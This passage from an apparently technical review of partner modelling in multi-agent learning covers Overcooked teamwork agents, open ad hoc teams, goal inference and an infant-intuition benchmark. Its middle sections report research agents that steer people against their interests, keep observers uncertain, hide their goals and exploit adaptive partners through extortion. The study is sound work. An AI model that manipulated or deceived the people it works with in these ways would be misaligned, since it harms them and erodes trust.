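TALENTS also scored highest in every kitchen except Forced Coordination when the methods trained on populations from fictitious co-play or MEP. Some of its leads were within the margin of error, as in Ring above. With the MEP population in Open, for example, it scored 721 ± 73 against GAMMA's 682 ± 15.

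In Forced Coordination, counters separate the two cooks, so neither can finish a dish alone. The researchers suggest that TALENTS and GAMMA did badly there because many of their generated partners were unhelpful, which left them with few rewards to learn from. Picking difficult partners more often made this worse for TALENTS.

A method called E3T came closer to TALENTS overall. In preliminary tests, it averaged 549 ± 25 across the kitchens, compared with 606 ± 28 for TALENTS and 374 for GAMMA. E3T trains without a population of partners. It practises with a single partner that mixes E3T's own policy with random actions, and learns to predict that partner's next action during training.

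Li, Shi and colleagues recruited 119 people online for the human study. Each person played three four-minute games in one kitchen (Open, Hallway or Forced Coordination), one each with TALENTS, GAMMA and the best-response agent, in random order. The researchers slowed the agents down to human speed, because people take only three or four actions per second while an agent could take ten. Teams with TALENTS scored significantly higher than teams with either alternative (p = 0.003 for the overall difference between agents). People also rated TALENTS higher than the best-response agent for fluency and trust, but the paper reports no significant advantage over GAMMA on either rating. The researchers excluded inactive players and people who failed attention checks. If they used a standard analysis, its degrees of freedom imply that the scores came from about 86 people and the ratings from about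 64.

### Sampling partners without identifying them

GAMMA uses its embedding space only to produce training partners. At the start of each practice game, it draws a vector z at random, and the decoder plays the partner μ_z. The cooperator learns a single policy π that maximises

J(π) = E_z[V(π, μ_z)]

where V is the expected return when the two play together. The policy never receives z. It has a recurrent memory, so it can still learn to respond differently to different partners. Sampling from a continuous space also gives it partners that fall between members of the original population.

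To sample training partners that play more like people, Liang and colleagues encoded a small set of recordings of human players, fewer than 40 for each kitchen, and drew partners from around the average of the resulting vectors. They also adjusted the autoencoder to fit these recordings.

Eighty people recruited online then played one-minute games of Overcooked with nine agents in random order. The researchers used two kitchens: Counter Circuit, and a harder one called Multi-strategy Counter, where players can make either onion or tomato soup and a wrong ingredient can ruin the pot. The table shows the average team scores:

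| Source of training partners | Counter Circuit, direct training | Counter Circuit, GAMMA | Multi-strategy, direct training | Multi-strategy, GAMMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fictitious co-play | 26 | 58 | 34 | 65 |
| CoMeDi | 57 | 72 | 27 | 35 |
| MEP | 76 | 81 | 64 | 88 |
| Human recordings | 54 | 60 | 85 | 78 |
| MEP and human recordings | – | 91 | – | 93 |

GAMMA significantly improved the score in six of the eight direct comparisons. The other two differences, a gain for MEP in Counter Circuit and a loss for human recordings in Multi-strategy Counter, were not significant. Combining simulated partners with human recordings gave the highest scores in both kitchens, but in Multi-strategy Counter the combined method's lead of 93 to 85 over an agent that had practised with an imitation of human players was also not significant (p = 0.43). According to the paper's text, the combined method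 scored 60 and 43 per cent higher than the best alternatives, but the scores in the paper's table give 20 and 9 per cent.

### What the population leaves out

CoMeDi's low scores in Multi-strategy Counter arose because none of its agents learned to use tomatoes. A player making onion soup and one making tomato soup can spoil each other's game beyond recovery, so CoMeDi's method did not favour a population with both kinds of cook. The autoencoder's training data therefore included no tomato use, a problem Liang and colleagues describe as "garbage in, garbage out". GAMMA couldn't generate a partner who made tomato soup, and its agent scored 35 with people, compared with 88 when GAMMA used the MEP population.

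The population also limits what an encoder can recognise. If every training partner makes onion soup, storing the choice of soup never reduces the prediction loss, so training doesn't make the encoder store it. As in type-based reasoning, the weights in TALENTS only rank the known types, so one type leads even if none fits. A simple check is to compare the leading type's loss with the loss from guessing uniformly among the kitchen's 27 actions, which is ln 27, or about 3.3. If the leading type does no better than that over many steps, the partner probably lies outside the population. Li, Shi and colleagues do not describe any such check.

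The 24 preference agents also cover few of the possible combinations of preferences. Nine likes or dislikes can combine in 2⁹ = 512 ways, but each agent has preferences from only one group. Washing plates and using the grill belong to different groups, so no agent likes one and dislikes the other, although a human easily might. The decoder may be able to combine these preferences, but the researchers acknowledge that TALENTS generalises only to partners who behave similarly to those in its training data.

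Tests with simulated partners can hide this limit. In Open, TALENTS scored 842 after training on the preference population and 710 and 721 after training on the other two populations. The preference population may have been more varied, but its members were also built the same way as the 12 test partners.

### Explicit embedding or recurrent memory

In principle, a recurrent policy can do anything that a policy with an embedding can, since the embedding is a function of the history, but the two differ in how easily they learn. In Overcooked, the main reward arrives only when someone serves a dish, whereas a module that predicts the partner's behavior has a new target at every step.

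Several results suggest that memory alone is often enough for an agent to work well with unfamiliar teammates. In *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)*, Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies and colleagues trained a small recurrent network to play Overcooked for reward alone. Its partners differed in how fast they could prepare ingredients and serve soup, and the network could decide which job the partner did. With new partners, it outperformed both a network without memory and a recurrent network that had trained with only one partner. Linear probes could predict the partner's speeds from the network's memory, and the predictions became more accurate during the game. When the network couldn't assign the jobs, its memory held much less information about the partner, even less than the memory of the network trained with one partner.

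The recurrent network could also adapt to a new partner mid-game. When, halfway through, a partner who was fast at serving replaced one who was fast at preparing, the rate of soup production recovered. This required training on games in which the partner sometimes changed, whereas the update rule in TALENTS already allows for a change. Mon-Williams and colleagues showed that memory can work, but they didn't test whether a network with memory works better than one with an explicit embedding.

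Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2025), in *CooT*, object that compressing a partner into a vector can lose information about how the partner behaves over time. Their transformer reads recent games with the partner in full and predicts the action that a specially trained best-response agent would take:

L = −log p̂(â | s, C)

Here C is the record of past games, s is the current situation and â is the best-response action. In training, s comes from a game outside C, so the transformer can't succeed by continuing a recorded game. The transformer starts with an empty record and adds each game as it finishes. The researchers report that CooT did better than PACE, a method that identifies partners, and than several population methods, and that human players preferred it. But CooT also learns from examples of the best response, which a policy trained only on reward doesn't receive, so its success may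 not come from leaving out the embedding.

Liang and colleagues gave GAMMA's policy the partner's vector. In Multi-strategy Counter, the policy learned faster and reached a higher peak score, but its score then fell as training continued. They attribute the decline to the policy overfitting to details of the encoder's output.

The strongest evidence for an explicit module comes from Yang and colleagues' system, PIP. They tested it in the TALENTS kitchen, with each cook's view limited to a 7 × 7 window around it. PIP starts from a recurrent policy like GAMMA's and adds a second memory that learns to predict where an unseen partner is and what the partner will do next. The policy receives a summary of this memory and a measure of how uncertain the predicted location is. When both versions trained with partners from the same improved generator, the policy scored 182 without the second memory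 and 249 with it. With partners from GAMMA's original generator, the scores were 163 and 183, a difference within the margin of error.

PIP's larger network does not explain its improvement over GAMMA. When Yang and colleagues enlarged GAMMA's recurrent memory until its policy had about as many parameters as PIP's, the score fell from 163 to 146. Also training GAMMA's original memory to predict the partner lowered the score to 89. In PIP, the reward can't alter the second memory, so the two training objectives don't compete over the same representation. But the prediction targets also differed, so this separation may not explain the whole difference.

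In another test, 66 people each played two-minute games with PIP, GAMMA and GOAT, a version of GAMMA that deliberately generates difficult partners. They also saw only the area around their own cook. Average scores were 476 with PIP, 356 with GAMMA and 370 with GOAT, and 48 people ranked PIP first. TALENTS was not among the agents tested.

In the TALENTS experiments, the system scored 651 in Open with a single partner type, which left nothing to infer about the partner. It scored 620 with four types and 866 with 11, but the number of types also changed which partners the cooperator practised with. So far, an explicit model of the partner seems most useful when the partner is often out of sight and a simulator can supply its true position and actions for training. LIAM outperformed a recurrent policy under similar conditions, and removing the belief message in PIP reduced the score most with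 the partners who were out of view most often. A recurrent policy trained with varied partners may learn enough from the reward if the partner's abilities soon become clear during the task.

### Teams whose members come and go

TALENTS and GAMMA each deal with one partner. In a larger kitchen, cooks may arrive and leave during a shift, so a policy that takes a fixed number of embeddings won't work. *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning* (Rahman, Höpner and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with graph neural networks, which represent each agent as a node and apply the same learned functions to every node and edge. When a cook joins, the graph gains a node, but the network needs no new weights.

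Their method, GPL, learns both to predict teammates' actions and to estimate the value of the whole team's combined actions. It then values each of its own actions by averaging over what the teammates might do:

Q(a) = Σ_b p(b) Q(a, b)

Here b is a combination of teammates' actions and p(b) is its predicted probability. Suppose a heavy pot is worth 10 points if a teammate helps to lift it and nothing otherwise, while a light pan is always worth 4. If the teammate will help with probability 0.7, going to the pot is worth 7 on average, so the agent should choose it. If the probability is 0.3, the pot is worth only 3 on average, and the agent should take the pan. To keep the number of combinations manageable, GPL breaks the team's value into terms for single agents and pairs.

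In Rahman and colleagues' experiments, agents with different fixed policies entered and left without warning, and GPL significantly outperformed several alternatives. *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* extends the method to agents that see only part of the environment, and attributes the method's success to learning how teammates' actions affect the outcome and inferring the hidden state.

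Later work has concentrated on the theory. *Shapley Machine* (2025) and *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) trace the theory from the stochastic Bayesian game, a model of teamwork with unknown partners, to the open version that Rahman and colleagues proposed. *Open Ad Hoc Teamwork with Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) builds on that version to justify representing a team's value as a graph, and proves that a form of Q-learning converges for open teams. The paper assumes that all teammates come from an underlying set of types unknown to the learner, and that graph neural networks can generalise to types absent from their training, so the proof doesn't establish that an agent will recognise a newcomer unlike any of its training partners.

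## Agents that adapt to the observer or hide their goals

An agent can mispredict even a familiar partner if that partner has been learning from it. Most of the encoders described so far assume that the modelled agent keeps one policy throughout an episode and acts as if nobody were modelling it.

Suppose a self-driving car meets the same commuter every morning. On Monday the car brakes for no visible reason, and the commuter, driving behind it, brakes too. The car's encoder represents the commuter as a cautious driver, so the car predicts that the commuter will brake again on Tuesday. But the commuter has concluded from Monday that the car brakes at random, and on Tuesday overtakes it. The embedding described Monday's driving correctly but didn't account for what the commuter learned from it. A longer recording of Monday would only increase the probability assigned to the wrong move. The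 fixed-share rule in TALENTS would detect the change after a few of Tuesday's moves, but it couldn't predict the change or link it to the car's own braking.

### Predicting the next strategy

Xie, Losey and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction*, start from a similar story about a car. They assume that a partner follows one latent strategy z during an interaction, such as one encounter on the road, and updates it afterwards:

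z_i+1 ~ f(z_i, τ_i)

Here τ_i is the controlled agent's own record of interaction i, and f, the latent dynamics, is the rule by which the partner changes. Their method is LILI, short for Learning and Influencing Latent Intent:

1. After each interaction, an encoder turns τ_i into eight numbers that stand for the partner's next strategy, z_i+1.
2. In training, a decoder receives z_i+1 and predicts the states and rewards that the controlled agent will meet in interaction i + 1. The embedding helps only if it anticipates what the partner will do next.
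3. The controlled agent's policy receives the predicted strategy and picks actions to suit it.
4. Reinforcement learning maximises the reward over many interactions, so the policy also learns to end one interaction in a way that leads the partner to a convenient strategy in the next.

Unlike LIAM, LILI never needs the partner's observations or actions. In one simulation, the agent chases an unseen target around a circle, and its reward depends on how close it gets. After each interaction, the target moves a little clockwise if the agent ended inside the circle and a little anticlockwise if it ended outside. A version of LILI that maximised only the current interaction's reward followed the target accurately. The full version learned to alternate between ending inside and outside the circle, which kept the target moving back and forth near the agent's starting point. The full version's average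 reward was −0.72, compared with −0.54 for an agent that knew the target's position and about −5 for soft actor-critic, the same learning algorithm without a partner model. In the other simulations, a lunar lander and two driving tasks, all of the partner's strategies suited the agent equally well, so it had nothing to gain by influencing the partner.

Xie and colleagues also had two robot arms play air hockey. One arm, the striker, aimed left, middle or right, always away from where the other arm, the blocker, had ended the previous round. A blocker trained with soft actor-critic learned to guard one half of the table and stopped 44 per cent of the last 100 shots, while one trained with LILI stopped 91 per cent. The blocker also earned a bonus for stopping shots on the left. With LILI, it drew 41 per cent of shots to that side, close to the 50 per cent maximum for a striker that never repeats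 an aim. When the blocker planned for only one interaction at a time, the shots stayed evenly spread.

These partners all followed simple rules. When the target's movement depended on the last five interactions instead of the last one, LILI's reward fell from −0.72 to −1.74, and with eleven it fell to −4.49, not far above soft actor-critic. The evidence with people was thin. Against one expert who also aimed away from the last block, the version of LILI that only adapts stopped 29 of 40 shots, and soft actor-critic stopped 18. The researchers had planned to test LILI more fully against people, but its policy was too brittle. It had learned to block with the edges of the paddle, which failed more often when human shots were imprecise.

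### Partners who change their rules

LILI learns a single rule for how partners change, but people react differently from one another and may change how they react over time. In *Learning Latent Representations to Co-Adapt to Humans*, Parekh and Losey (2022) simulated partners who switched to another rule once every 100 interactions on average. With these partners, LILI performed little better than soft actor-critic. Parekh and Losey's method, RILI, represents both the partner's current strategy and the partner's current rule for updating it, and it performed nearly as well as an agent that was given the strategy.

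Next, 22 people played a version of the chasing game, hiding from the agent on the circle. Over 15,000 rounds, RILI caught them 37 per cent more often than LILI. In another experiment, a robot arm had to pick the same block as a person from a row of five. LILI reached for the middle block 87 per cent of the time, although people chose it in only a third of those rounds. The middle block is the safest choice for a robot that can't predict the person, so this suggests LILI's embedding was of little use. An earlier account, *RILI* (2022), reports that a robot learned to steer people towards building the right tower within 35 interactions, but the researchers had assigned each person a rule to follow.

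A partner may also change strategy in the middle of an episode. In *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) update the embedding of the partner's strategy at every step from the last few steps of play. They trained their agent only on recordings of pairs of people playing Overcooked, in kitchens where pure tomato soup earned double. The agent learned to stand between its partner and the onions until the partner turned towards the tomatoes, then return to its own work. With ten human players, it scored higher than both an adapted version of LILI and an agent that received the same history without a separate embedding. All the methods scored about the same with a scripted partner who always took onions, so the advantage came from changing what people did.

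Such influence may not last. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, had 45 people online and ten in a driving simulator meet a self-driving car 36 times each. The car tried to make them slow down or give way. It succeeded at first, but by the end people passed it more often or drove further. This car used a game-theoretic model of the driver, not a learned embedding. Sagheb and colleagues argue that latent-strategy methods share the weakness, because they let z change but keep the rule for changing it fixed. They add a second hidden variable, φ, for the rule itself:

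z_t+1 = g_s(s_t, actions, z_t, φ_t)

φ_t+1 = g_l(s_t, actions, φ_t)

In the commuter's case, z might be "drive cautiously" and φ the habit of giving way whenever the car brakes. A planner that tracked both kept its influence over 20 drivers for 30 interactions in each of two settings. It also beat a latent-strategy method, but only with simulated people. *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026) similarly separates a fast strategy from a slow belief, and notes that the belief affects actions only through the strategy. A short recording therefore gives only indirect evidence about the belief.

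### When both agents are learning

In these experiments, only one side was a learning program. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, trained both sides on the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each of 100 rounds, two players choose to cooperate or defect. A player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both score more if both cooperate than if both defect.

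Each learning agent was a sequence model that received the whole history of the game. It played half its games with another learner and half with a simple player that had random probabilities of cooperating after each possible outcome of the last round. The agent was not told which opponent it faced and had to infer this in context, from the opponent's moves, while its weights stayed fixed during the game. Agents trained this way learned to cooperate with each other. When the researchers gave each agent its opponent's identity or parameters at the start, or removed the simple players, the agents learned to defect.

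To explain this, Weis and colleagues separated the process into stages. An agent trained only with the simple players learned to identify each one and respond well within a single game. The researchers then froze this agent and trained a new one against it. The new agent learned extortion, which means making it worthwhile for the opponent to cooperate while taking the larger share itself. When two extorters trained together, they pushed each other towards cooperation.

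The extortion stage is the most relevant to partner modelling because the new agent exploited the frozen agent's skill at inferring its opponent and adapting. A controlled agent that responds to an embedding of its partner could have the same weakness, since the partner can choose its behaviour to get the response it wants. The evidence comes from one game with two actions, so it shows that this can happen but not how often it would in richer tasks.

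### Adapting to a partner and steering one

The version of LILI that only adapts to the other agent and the version that steers it use the same encoder, but the first policy maximises reward over one interaction and the second over many. Xie and colleagues gave no reward for influence, so a designer could produce a steering agent just by training it to maximise reward over a longer horizon.

Sagheb and colleagues define influence as a change in the robot's policy that raises the robot's expected reward and leads the person to act differently, whether or not the person benefits. In their driving studies, the car earned reward for slowing people down while the people earned points for making progress, so the car succeeded by hindering the drivers. They warn that unregulated influence can harm people, for instance if cars keep merging in front of drivers and make them more aggressive.

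Hong and colleagues call influence a "double-edged sword" even when an agent and its partner share a task. An agent that knows more than its partner can coach it, but an agent with the wrong objective will steer people towards the wrong behaviour. Hong and colleagues cite recommender systems that waste people's time and increase polarisation. They suggest giving agents a proper measure of their own uncertainty, which would help if an agent is mistaken about what people want, but not if its designer wants something else.

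An agent can also steer others by keeping them uninformed. In another of Sagheb and colleagues' studies, a drone repeatedly crossed the path of people carrying blocks. Its reward included a bonus for keeping them uncertain about its goal, and in practice it switched at random between giving way early and giving way late. In tests with 11 people, it had to back up for less time than a more predictable drone did.

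### Hiding or revealing a goal

The drone needed a model of what people would infer. Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, train an agent to conceal or reveal its goal without any model of the observer. Alice knows the goal G of each episode, and Bob must infer it by watching her. Alice trains alone and maximises

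E[reward] + β I(A; G | S)

where I(A; G | S) is the mutual information between her action and her goal, given the state she is in. A positive β rewards her for revealing the goal and a negative β for hiding it. The information equals the average, over her goals and the states she visits, of

KL(π_g(a | s) ‖ π_0(a | s))

Here π_g is her policy for goal g, and π_0 is the average of her policies over the goals. Suppose there are two equally likely goals, and at some square Alice goes left with probability 0.9 for the first goal and 0.1 for the second. Otherwise she goes right. Her move then carries 0.53 bits about the goal, out of a possible 1, and an observer who sees her go left can raise the probability of the first goal from 0.5 to 0.9. If she goes up whichever goal she has, her move carries no information about the goal, and the probability stays at 0.5 however good the encoder is. For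 observers who see where Alice is but not what she does, Strouse and colleagues instead use the information her states carry about the goal.

The researchers tested the method on a 5 × 5 grid with goals in the two top corners. An Alice trained to reveal her goal moved sideways at once. An Alice trained to hide it went straight up as far as she could before turning, which took no extra steps. They then froze each Alice and trained Bobs to race her to the goal. Bob's recurrent network read her states and actions and formed a belief about the goal, much as the encoders in earlier sections do. He took about 30 per cent longer with an Alice who hid her goal than with one who revealed it. Each result comes from the best of ten Bobs, all trained with the Alice they faced, so unfamiliarity doesn't explain the delay.

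In a second game, Alice had to fetch a key before going through one of two doors. She could take the key for the right door, which revealed her goal, or walk further for a master key that opened both. Bob had a shorter route to the doors. When Alice had no reason to hide her goal, she took the direct route, and Bob beat or tied with her almost every time. With a negative β, she learned to fetch the master key in about half of the training runs, giving up some reward in training to keep her goal secret. Bobs who trained with these Alices beat or tied with them in much less than half of the games.

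### What incentives do to an embedding

*AI Deception* (2025) distinguishes this kind of ambiguity from pretending to have another goal, which usually gives up more reward at first but misleads the observer more strongly. Strouse and colleagues' term produces only ambiguity. If Alice always set off towards the wrong corner, her moves would carry as much information as honest ones, and a Bob who trained with her would learn to reverse them. Pretence works on an observer that has trained with honest agents. In the example above, such an observer would give the left-hand goal a probability of 0.9 after one step to the left. If Alice were bluffing, the observer's loss would be 2.30, compared with 0.69 if she had gone up and left it undecided.

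An embedding's reliability depends on whether the modelled agent benefits from being understood. The same encoder could be accurate for a teammate that benefits from being predictable, uninformative for a rival that delays its choice, and confidently wrong about a rival that bluffs. Accuracy on agents that neither gain nor lose from being understood is weak evidence that the encoder will work on either rival. The ToMnet and LIAM experiments used agents with fixed policies, which couldn't learn to hide their goals from the observer.

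Few studies have directly tested learned encoders on agents that hide their intentions, and those tests were small. Bob faced concealment in tiny grids with two goals. The people who played tag with RILI had good reason to be unpredictable, but the researchers limited how far the players could move between rounds. Other studies focus on the deceiver. *Deceptive Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (Savas, Verginis and Topcu, 2021) predicts the observer's guesses with a mathematical model and evaluates its deceptive agents in user studies. *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games* (2022) assumes observers that apply Bayes' rule and know how each role plays. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026) addresses the harder case of an observer that learns from repeated encounters.

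An observer that can act needn't wait for the goal to show. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, have a robot steer people towards "critical decision points", where different goals call for different next moves. Making pancakes and making muffins both start with mixing batter, for example, so a robot learns more once the cook has to choose between a pan and a tin. The robot scores a state by how much the policies for the possible goals disagree there:

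M(s) = Σ_i<j D(π_i(a | s), π_j(a | s))

D is any symmetric measure of the difference between two policies. With two equally likely goals and the Jensen–Shannon divergence as D, this is the quantity that Strouse and colleagues' Alice minimises when she hides her goal, so the robot seeks out the states that she would avoid. In a cooking task and a game of hide-and-seek, the robot inferred people's goals earlier and more accurately than the comparison methods did. But Ghose and colleagues assume that the person keeps one goal from a known list and follows one of the policies listed for it. A person hiding their goal who knew this could imitate another goal's policy at a decision point, making the robot more confident in the wrong goal.

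## What embeddings capture and miss about goals

An encoder can miss an agent's goal even when the agent isn't hiding it. Suppose an observer trains on two equally common kinds of agent, one that wants the blue object and one that wants whatever is nearest the door. In every training room the blue object is nearest the door, so both kinds walk to it along the same routes.

No encoder can use these trajectories to distinguish the two kinds, because both kinds produce the same trajectories. Labels wouldn't help an encoder that learns by prediction either, since the best prediction is the same for both kinds. In the earlier tests for shortcuts, the policies did differ during training, so the encoder had a difference to find.

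Now someone moves the blue object to the far wall and leaves a red one by the door. The two kinds of agent set off in different directions, but the observer makes the same prediction for both. If it gives each object a probability of 0.5, its loss is 0.69 for either kind. If it gives blue 0.9, its loss is 0.11 for the agents that want blue and 2.30 for the others, an average of 1.20. The training data doesn't favour either prediction, so the result depends on how the particular network generalises to a room unlike any in its training data.

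### How far behaviour narrows down a goal

More varied rooms would help distinguish the goal of reaching the blue object from the goal of reaching the object nearest the door. If the blue object is nearest the door in only one room in four, the two goals lead to the same object in three consecutive rooms only one time in 64. An observer trained on such rooms can lower its loss by storing which goal an agent has. This is probably why the ToMnet's embeddings clustered by favourite object, since its mazes put the objects in different places.

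A prior over goals also helps to distinguish between goals that fit the same observations. "Blue" and "blue until next Tuesday, then red" fit everything observed so far equally well, but few agents have the second goal. An amortised observer learns its prior from the training population, so it will tend to miss any goal that is rare there, even if it is common elsewhere.

Variety has limits, though, if the observer wants the agent's reward function and not just a prediction. Take any reward R and add a term that depends on a function Φ of the state:

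R′(s, s′) = R(s, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s′ is the next state and γ is the discount factor. The added terms cancel over a whole route, except for −Φ of the starting state, provided that Φ is zero where the episode ends. Every route from the same start therefore gains or loses the same amount, so the agent's choices don't change. With γ = 1, for example, a designer could reward an agent for each step towards the door and penalise it equally for each step away without changing its behaviour.

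*Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) shows when an observer can remove this ambiguity, assuming the agent errs at random in a known way. If the observer knows the agent's policy under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, it can recover the reward up to an added constant. This requires knowing the exact policy and having the right model of how the agent turns rewards into actions.

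Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) drop the assumption that the observer knows how the agent chooses. In *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, they treat a policy as the product of two unknowns, a reward function and a planner that turns rewards into actions. Many pairs produce the same policy:

| How the agent chooses | What it wants |
|---|---|
| Takes the best action for its reward | To reach the blue object |
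| Takes the worst action for its reward | To avoid the blue object |
| Follows a fixed rule and ignores its reward | Anything |

All three descriptions predict the same action in every possible room, so observing the agent in more rooms can't distinguish them. Preferring the simplest description doesn't solve the problem. The second differs from the first by little more than two minus signs, and Armstrong and Mindermann prove that such degenerate pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits the behaviour. They conclude that an observer needs some assumption about the agent's rationality that behaviour alone can't supply.

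An agent that walks to the blue object could want it, or could be trying to avoid it and failing. The difference doesn't matter to an observer that only predicts behaviour, but an observer meant to help must decide whether to bring the object or take it away. In practice, people watching someone walk to the object assume the person isn't trying to avoid it, and most research on agent modelling likewise assumes a roughly competent agent. In a simulator, this assumption can be true by construction. Doering and colleagues, for instance, simulate agents that follow a nearly shortest path to their destination, and do not claim that behaviour alone would identify the agents' beliefs and desires. The assumption is less safe for people, who make systematic mistakes.

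### Reading other agents' destinations from a network

A network not trained to model other agents may still carry information about where they are going. Matiisen, Labash and colleagues (2018), in *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?*, tested this with three agents that learned together, by reinforcement learning, to cover three landmarks, one each, without colliding. Each agent's network had two hidden layers of 128 units and no memory. It took 14 numbers as input, giving the agent's own position and velocity and the relative positions of the landmarks and the other agents.

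After training, the researchers recorded 4,000 episodes of 25 steps. At each step, they fitted a linear probe to one agent's hidden state to predict which landmark another agent would be covering at the end. They tested the probe on a quarter of the episodes. Using the first hidden layer, it was right 50 to 70 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. It beat chance even at the first step and became more accurate as the episode went on.

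Probes on the second hidden layer and on the raw observations were less accurate. The hidden layer can't contain more information than the observation it comes from, so the network had made the information easier for a linear probe to read. Probes on the actions did no better than chance. That result is little evidence about whether the agents took account of each other, because an acceleration to the left identifies a landmark only if one also knows where the landmarks are.

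Some of the probes' accuracy in predicting other agents' destinations may come from the agent's own plan. If every agent ends on a different landmark, then once one agent's destination is known, each of the others has only two possible destinations. A probe that could decode only the agent's own destination would therefore predict another agent's correctly half the time, and the probes did generally predict an agent's own destination better than the others'. Accuracy close to 70 per cent requires more information, though this could be as simple as which landmark each of the other agents is closest to. The label also records where an agent ended up, which may differ from where it was originally heading if another agent got there first.

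A network may also carry information that it doesn't use. A hidden layer passes its 128 numbers through learned weights, and those weights may discard the combination that the probe reads. Changing the hidden state along that combination would then change the probe's prediction but not the agent's action. Matiisen and colleagues didn't test whether such a change makes an agent pick a different landmark.

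Under the standard training method, each agent came to favour one landmark. In one run, the third agent covered the third landmark in 99 per cent of successful episodes, so its partners had no need to infer anything about it. To test the agents with unfamiliar partners, the researchers replaced two of them with simple agents that each went straight to a fixed landmark. The team covered all three landmarks 78 per cent of the time when the third landmark was left free, but only 5 and 2 per cent of the time when the first and second were left free, respectively, although the partners' movements made their destinations obvious.

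A probe can seem accurate on agents with fixed habits by always giving the same answer. Matiisen and colleagues therefore took their main results from agents trained with a modified method, which shuffled the agents' order in every episode so that none could rely on a partner's fixed habits. These agents did about as well with the simple partners as with each other. They may have been using the information that the probes decoded, or they may have been heading for whichever landmark the others were leaving free.

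### Eight trials and a surprise

A test can also check what a model predicts when two explanations of past behaviour imply different future actions. *Baby Intuitions Benchmark (BIB)* (Gandhi, Stojnic and colleagues, 2021) adapts a method from research on infants, who tend to look longer at events that surprise them. A model first receives eight familiarisation trials, in which a simple shape moves around a grid world seen from above, and then two versions of a ninth trial, one plausible and one implausible. The benchmark measures surprise as the model's largest prediction error at any step. The model passes if this error is larger for the implausible version, which would happen 50 per cent of the time by chance.

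The benchmark has five sets of tasks:

- **Preference:** the agent keeps going to the same one of two objects, which stays in roughly the same place. The objects then swap places, and the agent should follow the object.
- **Multi-agent:** the agent prefers one object in varied layouts. It should be more surprising when this agent goes to the other object than when a newcomer does.
- **Inaccessible goal:** going to the other object should be less surprising if barriers now surround the preferred one.
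- **Efficient action:** the agent has been walking around an obstacle. When the obstacle moves or disappears, the agent should take the new shortest path. The model shouldn't expect this of an agent that made pointless detours from the start.
- **Instrumental action:** the agent has been fetching a key to remove a barrier around an object. It should fetch the key only when the barrier is in the way.

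The Preference task has the same structure as the example of the blue object and the door. An agent that wants the object and one that wants the place would behave alike for eight trials, so the expectation that agents pursue objects has to come from earlier experience or from the model's design.

Gandhi and colleagues provide 28,000 training episodes, all of them plausible. In some, an agent consistently chooses one of two objects right beside it. In others, it crosses the room to a single object. The agent never crosses the room to choose between two objects, so a model has to combine what it learned from separate tasks.

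They tested three networks based on the ToMnet, each of which compresses the familiarisation trials into a character vector. BC-MLP encodes each moment separately and averages the results, while BC-RNN reads the moments in order. Both predict the agent's next movement. Video-RNN also reads in order but predicts the next video frame. The table shows the percentage of pairs that each network judged correctly:

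| Task | BC-MLP | BC-RNN | Video-RNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 26.3 | 48.3 | 47.6 |
| Multi-agent | 48.7 | 48.2 | 50.3 |
| Inaccessible goal | 76.9 | 81.6 | 74.0 |
| Efficient: obstacle changes | 94.0 | 92.8 | 99.2 |
| Efficient: irrational agent | 73.8 | 56.5 | 50.1 |
| Instrumental: no barrier | 98.8 | 98.8 | 99.7 |
| Instrumental: barrier not in the way | 55.2 | 78.2 | 77.0 |
| Instrumental: barrier in the way | 47.1 | 56.8 | 62.9 |

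BC-MLP's score of 26.3 on Preference is far below chance because it had learned to predict that the agent would go to the old place, so the correct outcome usually received the higher surprise score. The other two networks did not use the agent's preference and, in about 70 per cent of trials, predicted that it would go to the closer object. All three networks had learned in training to predict the agent's choice between two nearby objects, although BC-RNN was much less accurate than BC-MLP.

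High scores on other tasks may not require a model to represent goals. A model that predicts every agent will head straight for the object will pass the key task when there is no barrier and fail when the barrier is in the way, roughly as these networks did. On the inaccessible-goal task, one object is enclosed, so a model that has learned only that agents don't walk through barriers can predict a move to the other object without representing which one the agent prefers.

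### What infants expected

In *Commonsense psychology in human infants and machines*, Stojnić, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) showed the benchmark's videos to 58 eleven-month-olds over video calls. Between 47 and 49 infants took part in each of six tasks, counting the irrational agent as a separate task. The infants looked significantly longer at the implausible outcome in only two tasks. They expected the agent to follow its preferred object (p = 0.049) and to take an efficient path (p = 0.008). A smaller first experiment had found the same two effects.

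The other four tasks showed no significant difference. Earlier studies had found some of these expectations in infants, but often with live actors or familiar tools. Stojnić and colleagues suggest that infants may have treated a rearranged room as a new place, or may not have understood how the key worked. The benchmark's intended answers on those four tasks therefore rest on earlier studies. A high score on them doesn't show that a model shares infants' expectations about these videos.

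The networks still differed from infants on the most relevant task. Infants expected the agent to pursue the object, whereas BC-MLP expected it to return to the place and the other two networks expected neither. Stojnić and colleagues also measured the distance between each network's pattern of surprise and the infants' across all six tasks. The distances were between 0.297 and 0.492, compared with only 0.143 for a hypothetical observer equally surprised by everything. Infants showed little reliable difference on most of the tasks, which makes this comparison weaker evidence against the networks.

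### A model with goals built in

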